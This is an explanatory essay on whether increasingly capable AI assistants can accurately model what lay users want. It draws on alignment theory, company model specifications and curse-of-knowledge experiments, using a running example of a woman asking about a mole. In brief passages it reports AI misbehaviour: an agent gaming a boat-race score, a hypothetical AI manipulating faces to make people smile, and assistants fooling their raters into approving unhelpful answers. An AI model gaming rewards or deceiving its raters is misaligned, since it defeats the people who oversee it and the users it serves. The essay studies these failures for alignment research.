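# Can highly capable AI systems keep accurate models of what ordinary users want?

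## What it means for an AI system to model a user

An AI assistant that serves the public needs some model of the person it is talking to. This user model is whatever the system represents, explicitly or not, about that person's aims, preferences, knowledge and likely reactions. It can be a stored profile, but in a language model it may be only a pattern of internal activity that makes some replies more likely than others.

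A woman photographs a mole on her shoulder, uploads the picture to a chatbot and asks whether it is worrying. The chatbot has to judge the mole, but it also has to model the woman. She probably wants to decide whether to see a doctor and how soon, though she may only want to get to sleep tonight. Like most people, she hasn't mentioned her limits. Perhaps the nearest dermatologist is two hours away and she can't take time off before Friday. If she has never heard that change over time is a warning sign, she won't think to mention that the mole has grown since spring, so the chatbot has to ask. It also has to predict how she will understand its reply. A dermatologist could mark "Probably benign, dermoscopy advised" correct, and it would be a sensible thing to write to a doctor. But a lay user, meaning someone without expert knowledge of the matter she asks about, may stop reading at "benign"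 and skip the examination.

The capability gap is the difference in ability or knowledge between an AI system and the person it serves, in the field at hand. A system's estimates of its users might get worse as that gap grows. People who know something tend to overestimate how likely others are to know it or to judge as they do, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge, and an AI system might have the same trouble. But guessing what strangers know and want is itself a skill, and a more capable system might be better at it.

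### Four senses of "want"

A system can be right about what the woman wants in one sense of the word and wrong in another. These senses are distinguished in work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend or value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separated six things a system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Four senses matter most when one person asks one assistant for help.

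The literal instruction is the question as she typed it, and a bare "no" would satisfy it. Gabriel warns against this kind of literalness with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. His modern example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained to get a high score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. AI researchers broadly agree that they don't want systems this literal.

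The instruction serves an aim, which here is a decision about seeing a doctor. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of intent in work that people and AI systems do together, treats intent as the condition a person places on the outcome, and distinguishes two ways a request can leave part of that condition out. The detail may be underexpressed, as when the woman has Friday in mind but doesn't type it. It may also be indeterminate. Perhaps she has never considered whether she would rather send photographs to a remote clinic or wait for an appointment. She isn't indifferent, though. If the system showed her both options, she would form a preference as she chose between them. This complicates any talk of accuracy, because the system can be right or wrong about Friday, but for the clinic there is at most a fact about what she would choose if asked. That choice may depend on how the system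 presents the options.

Aims can also rest on mistakes. *Position* (2024), a paper on the goals of alignment, lists irrational and misinformed intentions among the problems with following intentions alone. What a user "wants" can therefore also mean the preference she would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts. She came for reassurance, but she may prefer an uncomfortable answer once she learns that doctors treat an early melanoma far more easily than a late one.

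Nobody can directly observe a user's preferences, so developers rely on what people click, choose or rate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that such preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (people limit their wishes to what they think they can get). For example, someone who has opened forty articles on harmless moles has revealed a preference for reading that moles are harmless, but may want to know whether their own mole is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those things and shouldn't itself be the target of alignment.

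The last part of the model is the user's interests, meaning what is good for her whether or not she would ever agree. Finding a melanoma early is in her interest even if she would refuse every examination. Medical knowledge bears directly on interests like this, so a system that knows far more medicine than she does could judge them better than she does and still misjudge her aim, her limits and her vocabulary. She is also least able to correct the system about her interests, because she can tell it about her schedule but can't check a claim about her own prognosis.

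### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, starting with their immediate desires, read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several, and a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content rewritten. Claude should also attend to final goals. Someone who reports one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out the others. It should also follow background desiderata, which are standards the user might not mention even if asked, such as staying in the same programming language. Two further items, autonomy and wellbeing, govern how Claude acts on its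 estimates of what users want. Claude may object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way, and it should care about the user's long-term flourishing without becoming paternalistic.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that as models get smarter and take more consequential actions, they have to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out a person's intentions and preferences.

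*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage about the user's preference on reflection. In it, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. The example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model can mention the possible regret, but its prediction that the user will change their mind doesn't count as consent, and the user still decides.

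OpenAI wants its models to make a prediction but partly refrain from acting on it. The same applies to flattery. A user can ask for a one-sided case, but according to Newsroom America's summary of the rule, the model should not infer that wish merely from what it predicts the user wants to hear. A model could correctly predict which answer would please the user and still be right to withhold it.

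These statements describe what the companies are aiming for and are not evidence that the models guess well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In an evaluation from before the October revision, OpenAI put overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole Spec, including tone and personality, so they can't show whether the models had become better at inferring what users want.

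### Calibration, resolution and the single user

"Accurate" runs two properties together. Calibration is whether estimates are right on average, neither too high nor too low. Resolution is whether they tell apart the cases that differ, such as easy and hard questions. Suppose 100 lay users take a five-question quiz about skin, and two forecasters who haven't seen the results guess how many will get each question right. (All the numbers are invented.)

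| Question | Correct answers out of 100 | Flat forecast | Shifted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What disease can repeated sunburn lead to? | 80 | 50 | 95 |
| What is a melanoma? | 65 | 50 | 80 |
| Which changes in a mole call for a doctor? | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Where can a melanoma grow away from the sun? | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| What is a dermatoscope for? | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 65 |

The flat forecast has perfect calibration but no resolution. The shifted forecast is poorly calibrated because it is always 15 too high, but it puts the questions in the right order and spaces them correctly. It is also closer on average, missing by 15 against 18 for the flat forecast. Mean squared error separates the two faults, because it equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. It is 0 + 450 for the flat forecast and 225 + 0 for the shifted one.

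The shifted forecast is also easy to repair by subtracting 15. No similar correction works for a forecast of 50 on every question, because it contains no information about which questions are hard. An assistant with the shifted error slightly overestimates what every user knows, and an instruction to assume less would fix much of it. An assistant with the flat error explains sunburn at length and then mentions dermatoscopes without defining them.

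Both forecasts concern a group. Population-level prediction means estimating how answers or choices are distributed in a group, and individual-level prediction means estimating what a particular person will answer, choose or want. Accuracy at the population level doesn't guarantee much accuracy at the individual level. A system that knew only the true column of the table could do no better than predict the more common outcome for each question, and it would be right about 68% of the individual answers. To do better, it would need evidence about the woman herself, such as the words she uses, what she asked last month, or her reply when the system asks her something.

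Without such evidence, an assistant assumes a typical user. OpenAI (2025), in the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, told its models to assume that users have goals and preferences "similar to an average, reasonable human being", partly to avoid asking them trivial questions. This substitutes an estimate about the population for one about the individual, which is usually sensible. Where it isn't enough, OpenAI asked for a robust answer or a safe guess, with assumptions stated and clarifying questions where appropriate. For example, OpenAI marked a flat "no" as a violation when a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, because the person typing may be a parent with a child listening. The model can't tell who is there, so it should pick a reply that works for several possible users.

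Relying on default assumptions about users can also do harm. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that users can't realistically foresee every detail an assistant will need, and that the assistant's prior assumptions may be bad ones, including negative stereotypes. The paper also cites a shopping experiment in which nudges strongly swayed many language models when products had matching ratings and prices. Giving the models explicit user profiles suppressed the effect. If that holds generally, other content on the page can determine what an assistant chooses when it has no model of the user.

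### Base models and post-training

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a base model only to predict text, using an enormous amount of it. Given the opening of a forum post about a mole, a base model continues it roughly as such posts usually go, including the misspellings and mistaken beliefs. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. OpenAI says that post-training for its own models includes fine-tuning on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant.

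Pretraining rewards a model for predicting a layperson's wrong answer when a layperson wrote the text, but post-training usually penalizes the model for giving that answer. So if a newer assistant is worse at predicting people, its greater capability is only one possible cause, and post-training is another. A fair test has to compare models before and after post-training, as well as small models with large ones.

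### Three readings of the question

The worry that capable systems lose touch with ordinary users could mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One reading of the question, *decline*, is that accuracy falls in absolute terms as capability grows. Evidence for it would be that increasingly capable systems make larger errors when predicting the same people on the same questions. The people have to stay the same because users change too, including through their use of AI. The type of error would also matter. A loss of calibration alone might need only a correction, while a loss of resolution would mean that the system could no longer distinguish between people or questions that weaker systems could tell apart.

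*Lag* is the milder possibility that accuracy rises, but more slowly than capability. This is hard to test because skill at medicine and skill at predicting patients have no common unit. One workaround is to count failures by cause. Suppose an older system gives 100 bad answers about moles, 80 because it got the medicine wrong and 20 because it misjudged the person. On the same requests, its successor gets the medicine wrong 10 times and misjudges the person 15 times. The successor misjudges people less often, but those errors now make up three fifths of its failures, up from one fifth, so users might well feel that it knows a lot but doesn't listen.

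*Disuse* would mean that the system can still predict accurately what users want but does not act on what it could predict. For example, the chatbot correctly estimates, when asked, that most lay users don't know what a dermatoscope is, but still writes "dermoscopy advised". Evidence of disuse must pair a prediction about a user with an ordinary reply to that user from the same system. The evidence would be stronger if prompting the system to make the prediction first improved the reply. The test must exclude cases where the developer asked the system to hold back. If a model predicts that a user will regret an angry email, warns them and then sends it as told, it has used its prediction in the way OpenAI intends.

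The answer may depend on the sense of "want", since systems may get better at judging what is in a user's interest while getting worse at guessing what a beginner knows. Researchers can also study the gap between system and user by comparing the same system's predictions about lay users and about dermatologists. Worse predictions about lay users could be an effect of the gap, or lay users could be harder to predict, for instance because they differ more from one another. The comparison therefore needs a baseline, such as how well lay users predict one another.

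## Theoretical arguments for and against a loss of accuracy

According to an argument from probability theory, knowing more should never make anyone worse at predicting people who know less. For example, a dermatologist may have all the information a patient has about her mole, plus what he sees through a dermatoscope. To predict what she thinks about the mole, he only has to ignore what the dermatoscope shows.

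### Why extra knowledge should be harmless

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, base the argument on the law of iterated expectations. Let X be 1 if the mole is a melanoma and 0 if it isn't. Let I₀ be what the woman knows and I₁ what the dermatologist knows, and suppose that I₁ contains all of I₀. Her best forecast is E(X | I₀), the expected value of X given I₀. His best forecast of her forecast is then

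E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

so he gets it exactly right. There is hardly anything to prove. Her forecast depends only on I₀, and since he has I₀ too, he can do the same calculation and get the same number.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient would put her chance of melanoma at 2%, while her dermatologist, after looking through a dermatoscope, puts it at 30%. He should predict that she will say 2%. Someone with the curse of knowledge predicts something in between, which Camerer and colleagues model as w times the forecaster's own estimate plus (1 − w) times the other person's. With w = 0.25, the dermatologist would predict 9%. A perfect forecaster has a w of 0, someone who thinks everybody knows what he knows has a w of 1, and the people in their experiments fell in between.

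The law shows only that extra knowledge does no harm under certain conditions, not that accuracy rises with capability, and an AI system may not meet those conditions. One condition is that the forecaster has I₀. The woman knows that the mole has grown since spring and that she can't get away before Friday, but a chatbot has neither fact until she types it, however much medicine it has learned. Camerer and colleagues admit in a footnote that, even for two groups of students from the same pool, they couldn't be certain one group's information included the other's. A system without I₀ can still average over what a user like her might know. If it gives those possibilities the right probabilities, its forecasts stay calibrated but lose resolution about her in particular.

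The forecaster must also be able to calculate with I₀ alone, and people make mistakes at this step. The woman must reason well too, because E(X | I₀) is the forecast of an ideal reasoner who has her information. If she believes that only painful moles are dangerous, her real forecast will be different, and to predict it the dermatologist needs to know her mistakes as well as what she knows.

Even if all of this holds, the law covers only her beliefs about a matter of fact. Her preference for hearing bad news by phone or in person isn't a forecast of X, so an argument about what she wants needs a different basis.

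### "It knows, but it doesn't care"

Work on alignment usually makes that argument about superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at nearly everything. That would include predicting people, so a superintelligence should know what they want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted this in his book *Superintelligence* but argued that it wouldn't make such a system safe. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of one of his chapters, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles. According to the summary, the AI would know what its programmers meant ("Yes, it knows"), but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant by that goal.

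Some critics replied that a machine too confused to tell happiness from a drug-induced stupor would be too confused to be a threat. The usual rejoinder is that programmers set the goal while the system is still weak. When it later works out what they meant, it has no reason to switch, because its goal makes no reference to what they meant. This argument doesn't fit language models well, because they learn a usable concept of happiness from text before anyone trains them towards a goal. People still disagree about how much that weakens the argument.

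Both sides of that dispute assume that the system has an accurate model of what people want. "It knows but doesn't care" is the most extreme form of disuse, and it depends on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a system that predicts everything better, but not necessarily for the systems that come before it. A system could improve at medicine and programming for years without getting better at predicting what users want, if nobody trained or tested it on that, and the argument doesn't rule out a temporary loss of accuracy. The argument also assumes that there is evidence of what people want for a good enough predictor to find.

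### What behaviour leaves open

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone is not enough evidence to infer what a person wants, even for a system that already predicts perfectly what the person will do in every situation. The system tries to split this behaviour into a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair fits if applying p to R gives the behaviour. Every reward function belongs to a pair that fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the behaviour anyway.

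Say the woman puts off seeing a doctor for three months. At least four accounts fit:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Puts off unpleasant things, against her own interest | To catch a melanoma early |
| Perfectly sensibly | Her free time, more than protection from a small risk |
| By habit, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| Always takes the worst option by her own lights | To see a doctor at once |

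Watching her elsewhere doesn't help, since anyone can extend each account to cover whatever she does there.

A scientist would normally choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and find that the silly accounts are simpler. Any pair that fits must contain at least the information in the behaviour, because applying p to R gives the behaviour back. An account on which she wants nothing, or wants exactly whatever she does, contains almost nothing more, so it is about as short as an account can be. A sensible account is probably longer, because it must also state how strong each of her biases is. For example, it may have to include the fact that an irrelevant number seems to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing her wants also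 adds almost no length. If the reward changes sign and the planner seeks low scores instead of high ones, the behaviour stays the same. Even a system that predicts her perfectly therefore can't use this measure to tell her wants from their exact opposite.

The result depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and the greater complexity of the sensible account is a conjecture with informal support. More important here, the result applies equally to a weak system, a strong one and the woman's sister, so it has nothing to do with the capability gap.

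The sister, though, does know roughly what the woman wants. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and lapses, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. An AI system could borrow these. People constantly write things like "she's only putting it off because she's frightened", and a language model learns to predict such sentences. But writing these sentences is also behaviour, so the theorem covers them too, and somebody still has to assume that what people write about motives is usually about right. That assumption seems modest, but a system relying on it would pick up people's disagreements as well as their agreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

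### When the model of human error is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people err will be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, analyzed how much this could reduce the accuracy of inferred preferences. Systems that infer preferences usually assume noisy rationality, which means that the worse an option is, the less often a person takes it. The system then picks the preferences that would have made the observed choices most likely.

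In the worst case, a tiny error in the human model is disastrous. For example, a slider from 0 to 1 might set how technical an answer is, with θ, also between 0 and 1, representing what the user wants. The slider is an illustration, but the mathematics is the paper's. The reward for setting the slider to a is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), which is highest when a = θ. The system sees the user make one choice, at the top of the slider, and infers that θ is close to 1.

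But when this user's θ is below 0.001, and only then, she finds a tiny stretch of the slider around that setting a billion times more attractive than the system assumes. The stretch can be so narrow that she still hardly ever chooses a point in it, so her overall behaviour barely differs from the assumed model. Yet anyone who knew about this quirk would take a choice in that stretch as overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0. She wanted plain words, and the system's estimate of θ is wrong by the whole length of the scale.

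Nobody is much like this, and Hong and colleagues say that their construction is adversarial, since it puts the quirk exactly where the data fall. They also prove a reassuring result. It requires the probability of the person's choices to be strongly log-concave in θ, which roughly means that one value of θ fits best and the fit gets steadily worse on either side. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

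where c says how sharply the fit falls away, and divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. Under that condition, a better model of people lowers the ceiling on the error. The condition often holds, because raising the value of chocolate won't make a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. It can fail in quite ordinary cases too, such as a small maze in which going up is best when the goal is worth little or a lot, but not in between.

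Hong and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Ten players piloted a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, and a system had to infer the landing pad's position from a policy trained to imitate them. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A system that assumes they are expert pilots will tend to interpret a crash short of the pad as an attempt to land there. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers changed the system's model of the pilot from near-perfect to more like the real players, with no sign that a small error in this model caused a large error in the inferred position.

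The test used only one number and ten players, but it shows how a machine could have its own version of the curse of knowledge. If a system assumes that users are as skilled as it is, each gain in its own skill can make its model of them less accurate. It can avoid this by modelling their limits separately, so that its predictions about them don't depend on its own skill. Assuming equal skill is probably the clearest theoretical reason accuracy could decline, and whether a system does so depends on its designers or training.

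The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) support the same conclusion. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality reduced the accuracy of inferred preferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a poor reward nearby because she never sees the better one. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two rewards are worth about the same to her. When the system assumed the correct kind of irrationality, that irrationality sometimes made preferences easier to infer.

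### When users and systems have different concepts

The arguments so far assume that the system and the user agree on what the options are. John Wentworth questions this in his essay *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that people care about things in their own picture of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They infer these things from what they see and hear, but they care about the things themselves, including ones they will never be able to check. He gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A more accurate picture of the world contains no ghosts, so an AI that uses one can't determine whether they are happy. If the AI adopts the person's picture instead, it will predict badly.

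The woman wants her mole to be "nothing", and she thinks of a mole as either cancer or nothing. The chatbot may distinguish a dozen kinds of lesion, including atypical moles, which aren't cancer but are more common in people who later get melanoma. She has never had to decide whether an atypical mole counts as nothing. Unlike the argument from behaviour, this one gets stronger as the gap grows, because a system that keeps refining its picture of medicine relies less and less on hers.

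In reply, Wentworth argues that "tree" tracks a real pattern, since examining one tree helps to predict the next, and that an alien with a very different picture of the world could still recognize it. Most of what users ask about also corresponds to real patterns, unlike ghosts. And a system trained on text has to represent the concepts people write with in order to predict what they write. It can keep both its own picture of the world and its users', and translate between them, as doctors do when they explain a biopsy. Translation won't settle whether an atypical mole is "nothing", but the chatbot can tell the user what an atypical mole is and let her decide how much it matters.

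### Feedback from users who can't judge the answer

Perhaps developers could let users correct the system instead of relying on theory. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. This works to the extent that people can tell which answer is better for them. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one, and a user who understands the subject picks the better one 90% of the time. Each choice then gives the developer about 0.53 bits of information. If she picks it only 60% of the time, each choice gives about 0.03 bits, and the developer needs about 18 times as many choices to learn as much.

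If a user picks the better answer less than half the time, a developer who takes her choices at face value learns the wrong lesson, and more choices only make the developer more confident in it. This could easily happen when users ask about a photograph of a mole, because "I can't tell from this photograph, so have someone look at it" is often the better answer, but "That looks harmless" is more pleasant to hear. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of RLHF, citing earlier work on assistants that fool their raters into approving of unhelpful actions. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He puts the worlds with visible mass graves last but overlooks the killing in the others, so the AI learns that he prefers genocides to be kept out of the news.

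A fairly good reply is that the woman can't rate the diagnosis, but she can report whether Friday suits her and whether the explanation frightened her. The chatbot doesn't know these things, so her reports about them remain just as useful as it learns more dermatology. To check the diagnosis, developers can ask dermatologists or wait to see which moles turn out to be melanomas. Feedback therefore becomes weaker evidence mainly about her interests and what she would prefer if she had the facts. Her report of what she understood is only partly reliable, because a user who stops reading at "benign" will say that she understood perfectly.

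### Assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues also object that RLHF rewards single replies, which discourages an assistant from asking questions or admitting doubt. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had proposed a setup in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that gives an assistant a reason to find out what a person wants. Researchers now often call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, θ. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The person also knows this distribution. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it, so nobody has to program learning or teaching as a goal.

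In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. If the robot starts by treating every θ as equally likely and then sees her make two staples, it can infer only that θ is between 0 and 1/3. Its best policy is to act on the average, 1/6, and make 90 staples, which are worth 75 to her on average, compared with 50 for the even split.

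But she can do better than follow that rule. Take θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Over both turns, the two choices are equally good when 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item, which happens at θ = 41/92. Her best strategy is to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. A user who understands the robot will therefore act slightly against her immediate preference to show it what she wants.

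The robot has to know that she is doing this. Two staples imply an average θ of 0.25 if she takes the better option each time, about 0.22 with best play, and 0.17 under the one-third rule. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. Here too, the robot does worse if it overrates her. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot served the person best when it expected her to be moderately reliable. If it expected perfection, too many different preferences led to the same route, and she had no way to show it which was hers.

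In an assistance game, a wrong first guess about what someone wants does less harm, but the assistant still needs an accurate model of how that person behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses without seeing the plan. With the assistant's help, the completed share of a simulated player's house rose from about 71% to 80%, and the player's own building actions fell from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

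Those players could see the house they were supposed to build. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the person acts rationally, but its method still assumes that the person fully knows their own preferences. Where the woman with the mole hasn't yet formed a preference, as with the remote clinic, the system has none to infer.

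### Whether the human curse carries over to machines

The curse of knowledge is a finding about people, and it may have a cause that machines lack. People often predict what others think by asking what they would think themselves and then adjusting for the difference, usually by too little. For example, a dermatologist guessing how patients understand "benign" starts from what the word means to him. If this is the cause, a wider gap between the two people produces a larger error because there is more to adjust for.

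A language model has no obvious need to use itself as a template for other people. During pretraining, it learned to predict text by people at every level of skill, from beginners to professors. This gave it direct practice at reasoning from only the information another person has. Larger models might get better at this, which the large studies of scale can test. On this view, how far a system surpasses people hardly matters, because it has learned from beginners' writing either way.

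A language model may misjudge what ordinary users want because it was never a beginner in the way a human expert was. A dermatologist may remember what confused him when he started, but a model depends on what beginners write, and people seldom write about what they don't know they're missing. For example, a patient who doesn't know that a growing mole matters may leave it out of her question, and she is unlikely to write about the omission later. Post-training could also make the model's guesses about other people less accurate, because a model trained to give the right answer may predict that they would give it too.

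Researchers can use the index w to tell these possibilities apart. They can ask a model for its own answers and its predictions of lay users' answers, then collect the users' actual answers. If the predictions lean towards the model's own answers, w is above zero and the model makes the same error people do. If the predictions are wrong in no consistent direction, the model more likely knows too little about beginners. If w is near zero in a base model but higher in the assistant built from it, the cause is probably post-training rather than scale.

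## Laboratory experiments on well-informed people predicting less-informed ones

The index w comes from an experiment on company earnings. Camerer and colleagues tested whether people with extra information could ignore it when doing so would earn them money, as an ideal forecaster would under the law of iterated expectations.

### Forecasting someone else's forecast

Fifty-one business students at the Wharton School forecast the 1980 earnings per share of eight real companies. For each company they had ten years of past earnings and a report on its prospects from Value Line, a service for investors. They earned a dollar for each forecast within 10% of the true figure. The researchers then gave other students the same reports with the 1980 earnings filled in. These informed students guessed the first group's average forecast, again for money.

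The 1980 figure couldn't help them, since nobody in the first group had seen it, but their guesses leaned towards it anyway. Rearranging the earlier formula for w shows how far:

w = (guess − uninformed forecast) / (true figure − uninformed forecast)

In an invented example, the uninformed students forecast $2.00 on average and the company earned $3.00. An informed student who guesses that their average was $2.40 is off by 40 cents of the one-dollar gap between forecast and truth, so her w is 0.4. If the company had earned only $1.00, a guess of $1.60 would also give 0.4, because w measures how far the guess shifts toward the truth, whether the truth is above or below the forecast. It is a poor measure when the truth and the uninformed forecast are nearly equal, since changing the guess by a cent or two then changes w a lot.

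Camerer and colleagues use one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, to explain how the pull might work. Its earnings rose from $3.37 a share in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. The Value Line report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and should matter less in 1980. A reader who already knows the 1980 figure will probably think this remark made the increase obvious, but to a reader who doesn't, it is one of many remarks in the report.

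When 31 students at the University of Chicago guessed the first group's average forecast without knowing the 1980 figures, their guesses varied but were not consistently too high or too low, so the task itself did not cause the informed participants' consistent error.

Feedback did little to reduce the informed students' bias. Thirteen Chicago students who learned the first group's actual average after each guess were about as biased as 19 others who never learned it. With so few students and only eight companies, this shows at most that feedback doesn't quickly remove the bias.

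Trading helped more. Two groups of nine Wharton students bought and sold certificates that paid out the less-informed group's average forecast, so anyone who confused that forecast with the true figure risked losing money. Afterwards their guesses were about half as biased as those of the Chicago students, which in the invented example would mean guessing $2.20 instead of $2.40. The less biased traders roughly knew that they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers. Camerer and colleagues suspect that the others learned from watching them. The comparison with the Chicago students is rough, because the two sets of students came from different universities and the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. But the traders also improved on their own earlier guesses. Of the 131 guesses whose bias changed during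 the experiment, 83 became less biased.

### Tunes, telephones and puzzles

In 1990 the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a very familiar tune for someone else to identify. The tappers expected the tune to be obvious, but the listeners rarely found it easy to identify, according to *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006). A tapper can probably hear the melody in her head as she taps, while the listener hears only the taps.

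Newton's tappers knew one extra fact, while Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, studied people with different levels of skill. Experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long beginners would take to complete a complex task involving a mobile phone. In a second study, Hinds created the differences in expertise experimentally, which matters because people who become experts on their own may differ from others in more than what they know. In both studies, people with more expertise were worse at predicting beginners' times. Hinds concluded that experts may underestimate the difficulties beginners face, and that people with intermediate experience may be better judges. If so, predictions improve with some expertise and get worse with more, which is what *decline* would look like in an AI system as it becomes more capable than its users.

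Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, counted underestimation of task time in only 10 of 18 published comparisons for tasks under an hour, so it is less universal than psychologists have claimed. They also point out that people tend to estimate short tasks in multiples of five minutes, which can push an average too high or too low. But novices presumably round their guesses too, so rounding alone doesn't explain why experts did worse than people who knew less.

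Loewenstein and colleagues asked whether people notice that knowledge is hurting their predictions. In their first experiment, 14 students tried to solve a puzzle that needed a sudden insight. Six solved it within the ten-minute limit, and the average time was 422 seconds, counting the failures as ten minutes. Another 99 students saw the puzzle and predicted how long one of the solvers would take. They earned a cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if their prediction exceeded the solver's actual time. On average, those who knew the solution predicted 216 seconds and those who didn't predicted 281. Both averages were far too low, so knowing the solution made an existing underestimate worse.

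Another 53 students chose whether to share the earnings of a predictor who knew the solution or one who didn't. They expected informed predictors to earn more, $3.43 against $2.77, and 33 of them chose an informed one. Informed predictors actually earned less, averaging $1.46 against $1.77. The 33 out of 53 majority could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the students expected informed predictors to do worse.

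The second experiment used pairs of nearly identical photographs that alternated on a screen. In one pair, the only difference was that a helicopter's shadow disappeared. Such changes are hard to see, and only 20% of the 66 students found the difference when they hadn't been told what it was. Each student also predicted what percentage of uninformed classmates would find it, and earned up to $10 for an accurate prediction. They predicted 30% when they hadn't been told the difference and 58% when they had.

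For one pair of photographs, the students could give up 50 cents to learn the difference before making their prediction, and nineteen did. Those nineteen predicted 55% on average, while the others predicted 35%. None of the nineteen earned anything for their prediction, while the others earned an average of $1.49. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the price itself may have suggested that the information was worth having. That objection doesn't apply to the puzzle experiment, where the informed predictor cost nothing extra.

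### Why knowledge gets in the way

The most familiar explanation is that well-informed people fail to set aside what they know, so they adjust too little from their own view. If so, their predictions should improve when they rely less on that view.

She might also think an answer is common knowledge because it came to her easily. Her mistake would then be treating that ease as evidence about other people, rather than failing to set aside what she knows.

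Or she may have lost a useful cue. Before she learns the answer to a trivia question, her own difficulty with it is decent evidence of how hard others will find it. Once she has learned all the answers, she gets every question right, so her success no longer indicates which ones are hard for others. Relying less on her own view won't help unless she has better evidence to use instead.

The results with the photographs offer some support for this last account. Students who looked for the difference and failed to find it predicted that 22% of their classmates would succeed, which was almost exactly right. Students who were told the difference never had the experience of failing. But a person's own experience can also mislead, since the 13 students who found the difference themselves predicted 63% and were no more accurate than those who had been told.

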